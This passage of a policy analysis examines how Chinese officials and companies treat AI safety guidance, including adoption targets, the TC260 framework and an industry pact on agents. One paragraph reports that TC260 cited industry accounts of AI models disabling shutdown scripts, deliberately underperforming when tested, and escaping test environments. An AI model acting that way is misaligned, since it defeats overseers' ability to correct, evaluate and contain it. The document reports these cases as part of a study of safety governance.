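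*Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (Guojun He, Shaoda Wang and Bing Zhang, 2020) compares factories just upstream and just downstream of water monitoring stations. A station picks up pollution only from upstream, so a leader who wants good readings will be strict with the upstream factories and can leave the downstream ones alone. In polluting industries, the upstream factories emitted over 57 per cent less chemical oxygen demand than their downstream neighbours and were over 24 per cent less productive. The productivity gap appeared only after the government linked promotion to the readings, and it came mostly from cities with ambitious leaders.

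These results suggest that an AI safety target could work, but that officials would improve only what it measured. If a province scored its cities on how often local chatbots refuse forbidden questions, refusal rates would rise, but nobody would learn much about whether a model could help someone write malware.

Growth policies have a further advantage, because local governments copy them from above and from each other. *Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (Hanming Fang, Ming Li and Guangli Lu, 2025) used language models to analyse about three million documents that central, provincial and city governments issued between 2000 and 2022, then matched the policies to data on firms. It found that policies pass down from higher levels of government and spread between regions, and that the drawbacks include overcapacity and industries in unsuitable places. The study covers industrial policy,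 so it is only indirect evidence about safety instructions, which offer a city no new factories or tax revenue.

It is less certain than it was that growth earns officials promotion. *Does Performance Matter?* (Landry, Lü and Duan, 2018) found that economic performance counted for more in promotions at lower levels of government than at higher ones. Zhou Li'an, best known for describing a "promotion tournament" in which officials compete on growth, now sees cracks in it, according to *Economic Digest October 2026* (2026) from Sinification, a newsletter on Chinese policy debates. The October 2026 plenum asked for officials to be judged on public welfare and on how they handle problems they inherit. Another commentator in the digest, Bob Chen, expects fiscal discipline and technological breakthroughs to carry more weight. Under Chen's criteria, a mayor would do well by bringing in an AI company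 but would gain nothing obvious by testing its models.

### The numbers in "AI Plus"

The State Council addressed its August 2025 opinions on "AI Plus" (also written "AI+"), numbered 国发〔2025〕11号, to every provincial government and central ministry. It set targets for the adoption of "new-generation smart terminals, AI agents and the like" of over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. CSET (2025) translates the measure (普及率) as the "penetration rate".

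In the same document's safety item, the State Council asks officials to guard against opaque models, hallucinations and algorithmic discrimination, and to set up monitoring, early warning and emergency response, the mechanisms Xi had requested four months earlier. The item sets no numerical targets or deadlines. Elsewhere the document promises to "optimise" (优化) safety assessment and filing, as Huanqiu's *重磅发布!事关深入实施"人工智能+"行动* (2025) reported. In Chinese policy that verb often means making a procedure easier for companies, so a provincial office could read it as a reason to approve chatbots faster.

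Chongqing, a province-level city of about 32 million people, set a faster schedule than the central government. In December 2025 its government office told districts to pass 70 per cent AI adoption by 2026, a year ahead of the national target, and 80 per cent by 2027. The city's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), published in July, sets 2030 goals of more than 250 billion yuan for the core AI industry and more than 90 per cent for adoption. The same sentence of the plan calls for a "basically sound" (基本健全) system for safety governance, a standard that officials can declare met at any time.

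The adoption target may be easier to meet than it looks. The sentence that sets it doesn't specify whether 70 per cent refers to people, households or firms, or what counts as a smart terminal. A city could meet most of the target by counting phones with an AI assistant, which would take little time or money away from safety work. The risk to safety is greater where officials pursue the target by putting AI into hospitals, schools and government offices, because the quickest way to deploy a system there is to test it less.

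Local leaders also need the growth. China's economy grew 4.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, and fixed-asset investment fell 7.2 per cent in the first nine months of the year. AI is one of the few sectors where a mayor can still promise expansion.

### The rush to install DeepSeek

In early 2025 local governments adopted AI at great speed before any of these targets existed. DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with the premier the same day and one with Xi on 17 February. No published central document told local governments to install the model, but many did so within weeks:

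- **Shenzhen.** Longgang district put DeepSeek on its government network in early February. Futian district then introduced 70 "digital employees" based on the model, covering 240 kinds of task, such as checking the format of official documents.
- **Guangzhou.** The city's data administration installed two DeepSeek models on the government network in mid-February.
- **Hospitals.** At least 300 had begun using DeepSeek's models by early March, according to Dian Zeng, Yiming Qin and colleagues (2025) in *DeepSeek's "Low-Cost" Adoption Across China's Hospital Systems*. They asked whether this was "too fast, too soon", because the models can produce plausible but false answers that mislead a doctor.

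Security was often a lower priority. Many organisations ran the models with Ollama, a free tool that did not require a password by default. In a scan early that year, the Chinese security company Qi An Xin found that nearly nine in ten of about 6,400 active Ollama servers were open to anyone on the internet. The scan covered companies and hobbyists as well as public bodies, so it doesn't show that city governments were especially careless.

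Politics only partly explains the rush to install R1. The model was free to download and very good for its price, and private companies and foreign universities installed it too. Most reports of government deployments also come from the governments themselves, which had reason to exaggerate small pilots. But the announcements are good evidence of what local leaders thought their superiors wanted to hear.

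Some officials did set safety rules. Futian's rules give each digital employee a human "guardian" who answers for it. A national rule from 2022 already banned AI from automatically generating prescriptions in online consultations, so a doctor had to stay involved. In October 2025, eight months after local governments rushed to announce deployments, the CAC, the country's main AI regulator, and the planning commission published guidelines for using large models in government. The guidelines described the models as assistants to officials, warned against entering state secrets, and asked counties to reuse their superiors' models in principle instead of building their own.

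### The guidelines of 9 October 2026

A year later the Central Committee and the State Council issued a joint opinion on developing "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth based on advanced technology. The National Law Review's *China Issues Opinion on Developing New Quality Productive Forces* (2026) reports that, according to a planning commission official, the opinion turns Xi's statements on the subject since 2023 into 19 tasks. The Chinese text, which Xinhua published in full, treats investment and AI safety very differently, although Reuters gave them equal space in its headline, *China vows to curb tech investment bubbles, keep AI risks under check* (2026).

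AI safety comes at the end of item 10, which calls for fully implementing AI Plus, with humanoid robots, AI phones, more computing power and pilot bases for industrial uses. The last sentence calls for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response "to ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable". The wording comes from Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025. The leadership added no deadline, minimum standard or responsible department.

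Item 15 calls for officials to strengthen the governance of AI and biotechnology, and for regulators to make fewer on-site inspections and more use of data. The second instruction applies to market regulation in general and may be sensible for restaurants. But an inspector may learn more about an AI developer from a day with its engineers than from the forms it uploads.

The only threat of punishment is in the last section, where the two bodies strictly forbid officials to abuse policies in the name of new quality productive forces. They promise to "seriously pursue responsibility" when rushing in, blind investment and similar conduct (一哄而上、盲目投资等) cause major losses. In Ang's terms this is a red directive, or clear prohibition, while the sentence on AI safety is only a black one, or clear endorsement.

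The surrounding sentences are about bubbles and hollowed-out industry, though a lawyer could try to stretch the threat to cover AI safety. The final character in the Chinese phrase, 等, means "and so on", and "rushing in" need not mean investing. If a city hurried an untested medical chatbot into its clinics and patients died, investigators might call that a rush that caused major losses. But the Central Committee's financial and economic office and the planning commission, which will monitor and evaluate the work, are both economic bodies, and the opinion gives no role to the CAC by name.

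The threat came because a warning from Xi alone had not been enough, even on a subject where wasted money is fairly easy to count. Xi warned against rushes and bubbles in March 2024, according to *Lianhe Zaobao*'s *中国发文推动新质生产力 盲目投资造成重大损失将追责* (2026). Many cities rushed anyway. Researchers found that 257 of 291 published city plans for 2026–2030 list the "low-altitude economy" of drones and air taxis as an industry to develop, up from 23 cities in the previous round, according to Yicai's *不能一哄而上，国家发改委再发声* (2026). At a press conference on 20 October, Ren Zhongbao of the planning commission told cities to prove that they have the right conditions for an industry before planning it, and said provinces would have to control their cities' plans more tightly.

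### Is safety a red line anyway?

Many people who know the system would object that officials don't need a target to fear a disaster. China's leaders treat safety and stability as political red lines, so if an AI system caused serious harm, they would find someone to punish regardless of what the documents had said.

In 2008 the dairy company Sanlu, based in Shijiazhuang, sold infant formula containing melamine, an industrial chemical, and hundreds of thousands of babies fell ill. The mayor's performance targets did not include checking for melamine, but he lost his job, as did the city's Party secretary, and the head of the national quality inspection agency resigned. Officials could be punished in the same way after an AI incident, because the Party's accountability regulations are broad enough to cover one and the 2025 emergency plan at least mentions AI safety.

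The objection is strongest for political content. A company whose chatbot insulted Xi would expect trouble within hours, as would its local cyberspace office. This kind of safety (*anquan*) probably beats growth most of the time, and the filing system includes a test for it before launch. Baidu had to wait for clearance before opening Ernie Bot to the public, even though Beijing badly wanted a Chinese rival to ChatGPT.

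Fear of punishment is weaker for technical dangers. Suppose a mayor has a 30 per cent chance of promotion, which would fall to 20 per cent if he missed his adoption target. He also faces a 1 in 200 chance of a serious AI incident that ends his career, and careful testing would halve that chance but make him miss the target. Testing would lower his risk of ruin by a quarter of a percentage point and his chance of promotion by ten points, so it would be worthwhile only if he dreaded ruin more than forty times as much as he wanted promotion. These numbers are invented, and a mayor near retirement might weigh things differently. But a mayor would have to fear a rare disaster very much for it to outweigh a yearly score, especially as he may have moved to another city by the time it happens.

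Punishment after the event can also encourage officials to hide problems. Sanlu told the Shijiazhuang government about the contaminated formula on 2 August 2008, days before the Beijing Olympics opened. The city didn't report it to the province until 9 September.

The milk producers were gaming a measurement. Inspectors estimated protein from nitrogen, and melamine is rich in nitrogen, so watered-down milk with melamine added passed the test. Officials can also game safety statistics. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) studies "death ceilings", the limits on accidental deaths that Beijing began giving provinces in 2004. Exceeding a ceiling could block promotions. Far fewer reported totals fell just above a ceiling than just below it, which suggests that some provinces manipulated their figures. Provinces that passed the incentive down to city leaders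 reported larger falls in deaths, so the policy may also have saved lives.

A ceiling on AI incidents would be easier to manipulate than one on deaths, because an incident that nobody reports may leave no trace. A better target would measure work that outsiders can repeat, such as the share of large models that an independent laboratory has tested.

### Did Beijing reject a slowdown?

In September 2026 several news organisations described China as warning about AI while refusing to slow its development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, called for a more measured pace of development. The next day the minister of state security published his essay on AI's threat to political stability. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) presented the warning and the refusal together.

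The evidence for the refusal is weaker than that headline suggests. The minister's essay did not mention the American calls, according to Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that he wanted a comprehensive system for controlling AI risks set up swiftly, which is compatible with either a fast or a slow pace. Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’* quotes the official replies. A Foreign Ministry spokesman, asked whether China's AI industry threatened the United States, said that "threat narratives" and "malicious competition" would make it harder to cooperate on regulation. Global Times, a Party newspaper, called Amodei's plan to contain China's AI an "unrealistic delusion".

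Both were objecting mainly to an American plan for China to fall behind. Amodei supports chip export restrictions and wants democracies to keep their lead, so a Chinese official could hardly have welcomed his proposal even if he privately agreed that the technology was moving too fast. These replies are therefore weak evidence of whether Beijing would accept a slowdown that applied equally to both countries.

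The October guidelines are better evidence, because the leadership wrote them for its own officials. In them, four weeks after the essay, the leadership told every region to carry out AI Plus in full. The guidelines contain no request that developers delay a model until someone has tested it.

The leadership has been willing to slow the use of AI to protect jobs. On 23 October the State Council's General Office issued guidelines with 18 tasks in six areas, meant partly to reduce job losses from AI, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). Sinification reports that the General Office urged local governments to be cautious about AI in labour-intensive industries and to allow more time before deploying it. A mayor with an adoption target might normally ignore advice like this, but layoffs could lead to protests, and social stability has long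 been a veto target.

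## How should guidance that calls itself non-binding be read?

Companies are not legally required to follow China's most detailed official texts on AI safety. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, publishes a framework of AI risks and remedies every September. Leading companies have also signed two sets of promises, which are not legally binding either. Regulators have already turned parts of the framework into binding rules, but it is hard to tell in advance which parts they will choose.

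### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 writes the Framework under the CAC's guidance and releases it during the CAC's annual cybersecurity week. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC uses these updates to keep its influence over AI safety policy.

TC260 released version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024, less than two months after the Third Plenum. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reproduces the official English text in *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). TC260 said the framework was meant to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 and build consensus among governments, companies and others. The committee sorted risks into those inherent in the technology and those that come from using it, and proposed countermeasures.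 It asked developers to protect personal data, stop harmful prompts from producing illegal content, and make their models' decisions easier to explain. China Media Project pointed out that nobody yet knew how to do the last of these.

TC260 published Version 2.0 jointly with the national computer emergency response centre on 15 September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in this version, including new material on open-source models, jobs and weapons. TC260 asked developers to keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of their training sets, and introduced a scheme for grading risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for, and on what scale.

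TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026. The framework has separate guidelines for people who develop models, deploy applications, run them and use them, and adds sections on agents and robots. One appendix covers managing agents, and OhmyNews, a Korean news site, compares its approach to personnel management: each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a human approves its riskiest actions, and its credentials lapse when it is retired.

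The passages on AI escaping human control have changed a great deal. In 2024 TC260 treated this as a distant possibility, writing at the end of a long list of risks that AI might acquire outside resources, reproduce itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control.

In 2025 the committee made preventing loss of control one of its governance principles, as Zhang and colleagues note. It also added an appendix on trustworthy AI that lists human control first. Humans should keep the final decision at critical stages, and "circuit breakers" and one-click controls should be able to stop a system in an extreme situation. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates.

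By 2026 TC260 was citing industry reports of models that had disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately done worse when they detected a test, or broken out of a test environment into real systems. The committee named no model or company. In the preface it warned that AI was beginning to improve itself, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of progress could exceed human foresight and control.

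This is a considerable change in two years. But TC260 also calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) in version 3.0, so the document is not a turn against fast development.

There is very little evidence that companies comply with the Framework. No public list shows which of them follow it, and where they do what it recommends, such as protecting users' data, a statute often requires the same thing. The authorities could hardly have checked compliance with the other recommendations. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technical support centre, said regulators still lacked regular professional tests for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components, and for the strength of a model's safeguards. Li Yangchun, of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described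 a system that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators, but he was explaining how it should work and gave no figures for checks carried out.

### What the companies promised

Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the AI safety commitments of December 2024. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. The tests were to include red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and alignment checks, which examine whether it does what its developers intend. The companies also promised to find and fix vulnerabilities promptly. The July 2025 revision added a promise to assess abuse in "frontier fields".

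The promise to assess models before release is the easiest to keep, because the 2023 measures on generative AI already require it for public chatbots. A company that completes its filing with the CAC has kept this promise without doing anything new. Red teaming and frontier risk assessments would be better evidence that a company had done something new, but almost nothing about them is public. Zhang and colleagues report that DeepSeek tested its models for self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks, but did not publish the results. That is somewhat encouraging, since a company that cared only about its filing would have little reason to run such tests. But without the results, we don't know what DeepSeek found or whether the findings changed any release.

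Outside tests are also of limited help. When the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology rated two Chinese code-writing models as high risk in November 2025, the finding did not show that the companies had broken a promise, because they had promised to assess their models, not to reach a particular level of safety.

The third text is a "self-discipline convention" on AI agents (智能体发展自律公约), which twenty organisations released on 4 November 2026 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. They include the same academy and companies such as Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Xiaomi and Baidu. The China Federation of Internet Societies organised the drafting. 凤凰网's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026), which relays the academy's announcement, presents the convention as carrying out an instruction in the May 2026 agent policy to "strengthen industry self-discipline".

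Only some of the convention's eight measures are about safety; others concern connecting different companies' agents and spreading agents through industry. The safety clauses cover assessing risks in advance, monitoring agents while they run, and cutting off any that behave abnormally. The signatories also promise to share information about risks and to "strive" (努力) to ensure that models, plug-ins and skills come from reliable sources. They name loss of control over an agent's behaviour as one of the dangers. According to *Lianhe Zaobao*'s *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026), users keep final control over important matters. IT之家's *华为、阿里、腾讯、小米、百度、火山引擎等 20 家单位共同起草发布《智能体发展自律公约》* reports that the signatories also promise to develop compliance tests for agents.

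The convention is only a month old, so it is too early to look for compliance. The nearest thing to evidence is an interview in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, in which Tencent vice-president Zhu Dianjun said his company limits its agents' permissions, logs their actions and automatically blocks dangerous operations. He didn't say when Tencent introduced these controls, so they may predate the convention. The academy's deputy head, Ao Li, told the same newspaper that connecting agents across companies and platforms was still in technical trials, so the signatories have little to comply with on that subject yet.

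Enforcement will also be weak. The signatories said they would accept supervision by industry organisations and the public, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). The press accounts mention no audit, complaints procedure or way to expel a member. It's hard to see how the public could check an agent's internal logs.

### Eight signs

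The word "voluntary" on the cover describes a text's legal status, which is only one of the things a reader needs to know. Eight signs help to predict what officials and companies will do with it:

1. **Who issued it?** Lower bodies will study and quote a text from the Central Committee. That doesn't mean they will do anything specific.
2. **Whom does it address?** A text for officials will affect a company only once an official acts on it. If it addresses nobody, others have to turn it into instructions first.
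3. **What is the main verb?** No one can prove that an official has failed to "strengthen" something. "Institute" at least implies that something new should exist at the end, and "must not" is the easiest to enforce.
4. **Is there a number or a deadline?** Lower levels tend to copy a number into their own plans, and sometimes raise it.
5. **Does it name a lead department?** If so, that department will probably issue something further, since its superiors know whom to ask about delays.
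6. **Does it threaten anyone with punishment?** Officials facing a threat will act even if they disagree with the policy. They may also hide failures.
7. **What documents followed it?** These show what officials have done with a text. It is a good sign if a later document cites the text by name. Shared phrases are weaker evidence, because Chinese officials reuse stock wording.
8. **Do assessors or inspectors use it?** A company should treat a text as compulsory if the official who approves its product uses it as a checklist.

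On the day guidance is published, a reader can check who issued it, whom it addresses, its verbs and numbers, the lead department, and any threatened penalties. Follow-up documents and use by assessors may take months or years to appear.

The last sign is most clearly useful for GB/T 45654-2025, a voluntary national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services, from collecting training data to monitoring the finished service. Article 17 of the 2023 generative AI measures requires public chatbots to pass a security assessment before release. But the measures set only broad goals, such as upholding core socialist values and avoiding discrimination, and the standard supplies the concrete tests. A provincial official deciding whether a company's assessment is good enough will therefore probably compare it with the standard. A company may use another method, but it has to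 persuade the official that the method is as good, and few would risk delaying a launch over that. So although the standard is voluntary in law, it is close to compulsory for anyone who wants to open a chatbot to the Chinese public. This applies only to what the standard covers, which is mostly harmful content and security. If TC260 added tests for loss of control, it could make some of its own warnings compulsory in practice for public chatbots without a new law.

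### The signs applied to six texts

The table applies the eight signs to six texts. "None known" means that there is no public record of one.

| | Third Plenum clause, 2024 | Study-session readout, 2025 | AI Plus opinions, 2025 | Agent policy, May 2026 | Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Agent convention, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Central Committee | Xi, through Xinhua | State Council | CAC, planning commission, industry ministry | TC260, guided by the CAC | State institute and companies |
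| Addressee | Party committees | None named | Provinces and ministries | Probably officials and large platforms | Developers, deployers, operators, users | Signatories |
| Main verb on safety | "Institute" | "Hasten", "build" | "Guard against" | "Strengthen" | "Strengthen", "ensure" | "Strive" |
| Number or deadline | 2029 | None | Adoption targets; none for safety | None known | None | None known |
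| Lead department | None | None | Planning commission coordinates | The three issuers | None | None known |
| Threat of punishment | None | None | None | None known | None | None known |
| Later documents | None known that cite the clause | CAC briefing on the agent policy quotes it | Local plans, including Chongqing's | The convention cites it | None yet; earlier versions led to standards | None yet |
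| Use by assessors | None known | None known | None known | None known | Planned | None known |

The higher a source's rank, the more widely its wording was repeated. In his Shanghai speech of July 2026, Xi called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", in the English version quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI. Two months later TC260 put the same four items, in the same order, into the fifth principle of Framework 3.0, a technical document for developers, and ended the sentence with Xi's phrase about keeping AI under human control. But rank did not predict action. The Third Plenum clause has the highest rank of the six, and no public measure on AI developers cites it.

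A numerical target was the strongest sign that officials would act on a document. Chongqing told its districts to reach the AI Plus adoption target a year early. The State Council set no target for safety, and no province is known to have set its own. The 2029 deadline for the Third Plenum clause has had no visible effect so far, perhaps because it is far away and also applies to every other reform in the Decision.

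The firmness of a verb was a poor guide to whether an instruction was carried out. The Central Committee used "institute", which is stronger than "strengthen", but nobody has announced the system it called for. The three agencies behind the agent policy asked only for stronger self-discipline, and within six months twenty organisations had signed a convention. This is probably because a convention is easy to sign and an oversight system is hard to build. A reader should therefore consider how hard an instruction is to carry out as well as how firm its verb is.

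Naming a lead department seems to help with follow-through. The CAC co-issued the agent policy, and less than three months later it was in charge of drafting a mandatory standard on agents. No department was in charge of acting on Xi's study-session remarks, and different bodies took up different parts.

None of the six texts is known to contain a threat, so they can't show what effect threats have. One document outside that group, the 2021 opinion on private tutoring, threatened officials who failed to act and had a rapid effect. But it also contained clear prohibitions and named the departments responsible, so the threat may not fully explain that effect.

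Later documents are the best guide to whether Framework 3.0 will lead to binding rules, because TC260 followed the previous versions with work on formal standards. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, it published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry the Framework out. Standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by that autumn. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn this guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would do the same with the voluntary framework from its National Institute of Standards and Technology.

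The passages of Framework 3.0 on the risks of agents are the most likely to bind developers, because they closely match the dangers in the published account of the planned mandatory standard on agents. In these passages, TC260 lists four main risks: misused identities and permissions, plans that depart from what the user meant, compromised tools, and leaks or corruption of the agent's memory. The framework also warns about AI that improves itself, but the published account has no equivalent, so this will probably remain only a warning for some time.

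This is a rough guide, because six texts are too few to test eight signs and the outcomes were known before the comparison. Some effects may also not have appeared yet.

The signs should still help the founder of the hypothetical chatbot company in Hangzhou. She should treat GB/T 45654-2025 as compulsory. If she sells agents, she should start building the permission controls in Framework 3.0 now, because she will probably need them within a few years. She can treat the Third Plenum clause as background reading until an official mentions it to her.

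### Two ways to misread

Guidance that contains no penalty can still be followed by rules that are enforced. In September 2024 China Media Project described Framework 1.0 as "more a roadmap — or even a wishlist", but at least one of its proposals soon took effect. In the framework, TC260 called for standards and regulations on labelling AI-generated content. The CAC already had a labelling rule from 2022, but many companies ignored it, and some video services even removed the watermark for paying customers. Within a year of the framework's release, the CAC's detailed labelling measures were in force, and missing labels had become a target of its enforcement campaigns.

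Calling the Framework a "wishlist" was a mild case of this mistake, because China Media Project also called it a "roadmap" and expected the CAC to work out the details in later notices, which is what happened. "Wishlist" was also a fair word for some items, such as the committee's advice that the public should carefully read service agreements. The Framework was not the only cause of the labelling rules, since the CAC had regulated labels before. But a company that ignored the Framework in 2024 because it was not binding would have missed a year's notice of the labelling rules, which now apply to it.

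The opposite mistake is to treat every official sentence as an order. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* calls the May 2026 agent policy "rules" that "require developers" to control their agents better, although the Chinese sentence names nobody who must act. A reader would conclude that a Chinese developer with poor controls is already breaking the law. The mistake is easy to make because an English translator has to supply the missing subject.

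Databases can introduce the same error. In AGORA, Georgetown University's collection of AI laws and policies, the entry *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024) lists version 1.0 of the Framework as "enacted" and as applying mainly to the private sector. The editors presumably had only a few labels available, but anyone who compared regulation in China and California by counting "enacted" documents would be counting a committee's advice as equivalent to a statute.

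A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman described the contents of Framework 3.0 as recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the Framework isn't mandatory but works as a benchmark, and that regulators may follow it when they oversee AI products.

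Judging a document by its rank can also lead a reader to ignore good ideas. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing extreme risks that is more specific than anything the leadership has written. It proposes "yellow lines", which call for extra protection when a model approaches a dangerous ability, and "red lines", which could stop the model's development or release. It also suggests tests, for example of a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. No company has to use any of this, and few of the eight signs are present, but TC260 could borrow the tests if it ever needs ready-made ones for dangerous capabilities.

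### What an outside reader cannot see

Several of the eight signs may be present but not visible to outsiders. The most obvious example is a lead department. An internal task list may have assigned one to the Third Plenum clause in 2024, even though the published text names none.

The Party can also threaten punishment in documents it doesn't make public. It did not publish its 2017 cybersecurity measures for about four years. A province could similarly have added AI safety to its mayors' performance evaluations without announcing it. Outsiders would probably find out only if a city or university published rules that cited the provincial document.

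Whether assessors use the guidance is the most important sign for companies of how binding it is in practice, and one of the hardest to observe. The CAC publishes the names of chatbots that have completed the filing, but not the questions provincial officials asked or their reasons for sending applications back. A reviewer might already be using Framework 3.0 to question developers about loss of control, or might never have read it. Lawyers who handle many filings could tell, but their clients expect them to keep it confidential.

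Companies' behaviour is also mostly hidden from the public. DeepSeek's unpublished tests became known only through a report. Other signatories may have run similar tests without disclosing them, or may have run none, and the commitments don't oblige them to publish results.

An outsider can often show that a text is not an order by reading the Chinese sentence and checking the issuer's powers. Because of these gaps, it is much harder to show that officials are ignoring a text, since evidence that they are using it could be in a file that nobody outside the office will read. The table's "none known" entries are therefore weaker evidence than the entries that name a document, particularly for the Third Plenum clause, where most of the work would be internal.
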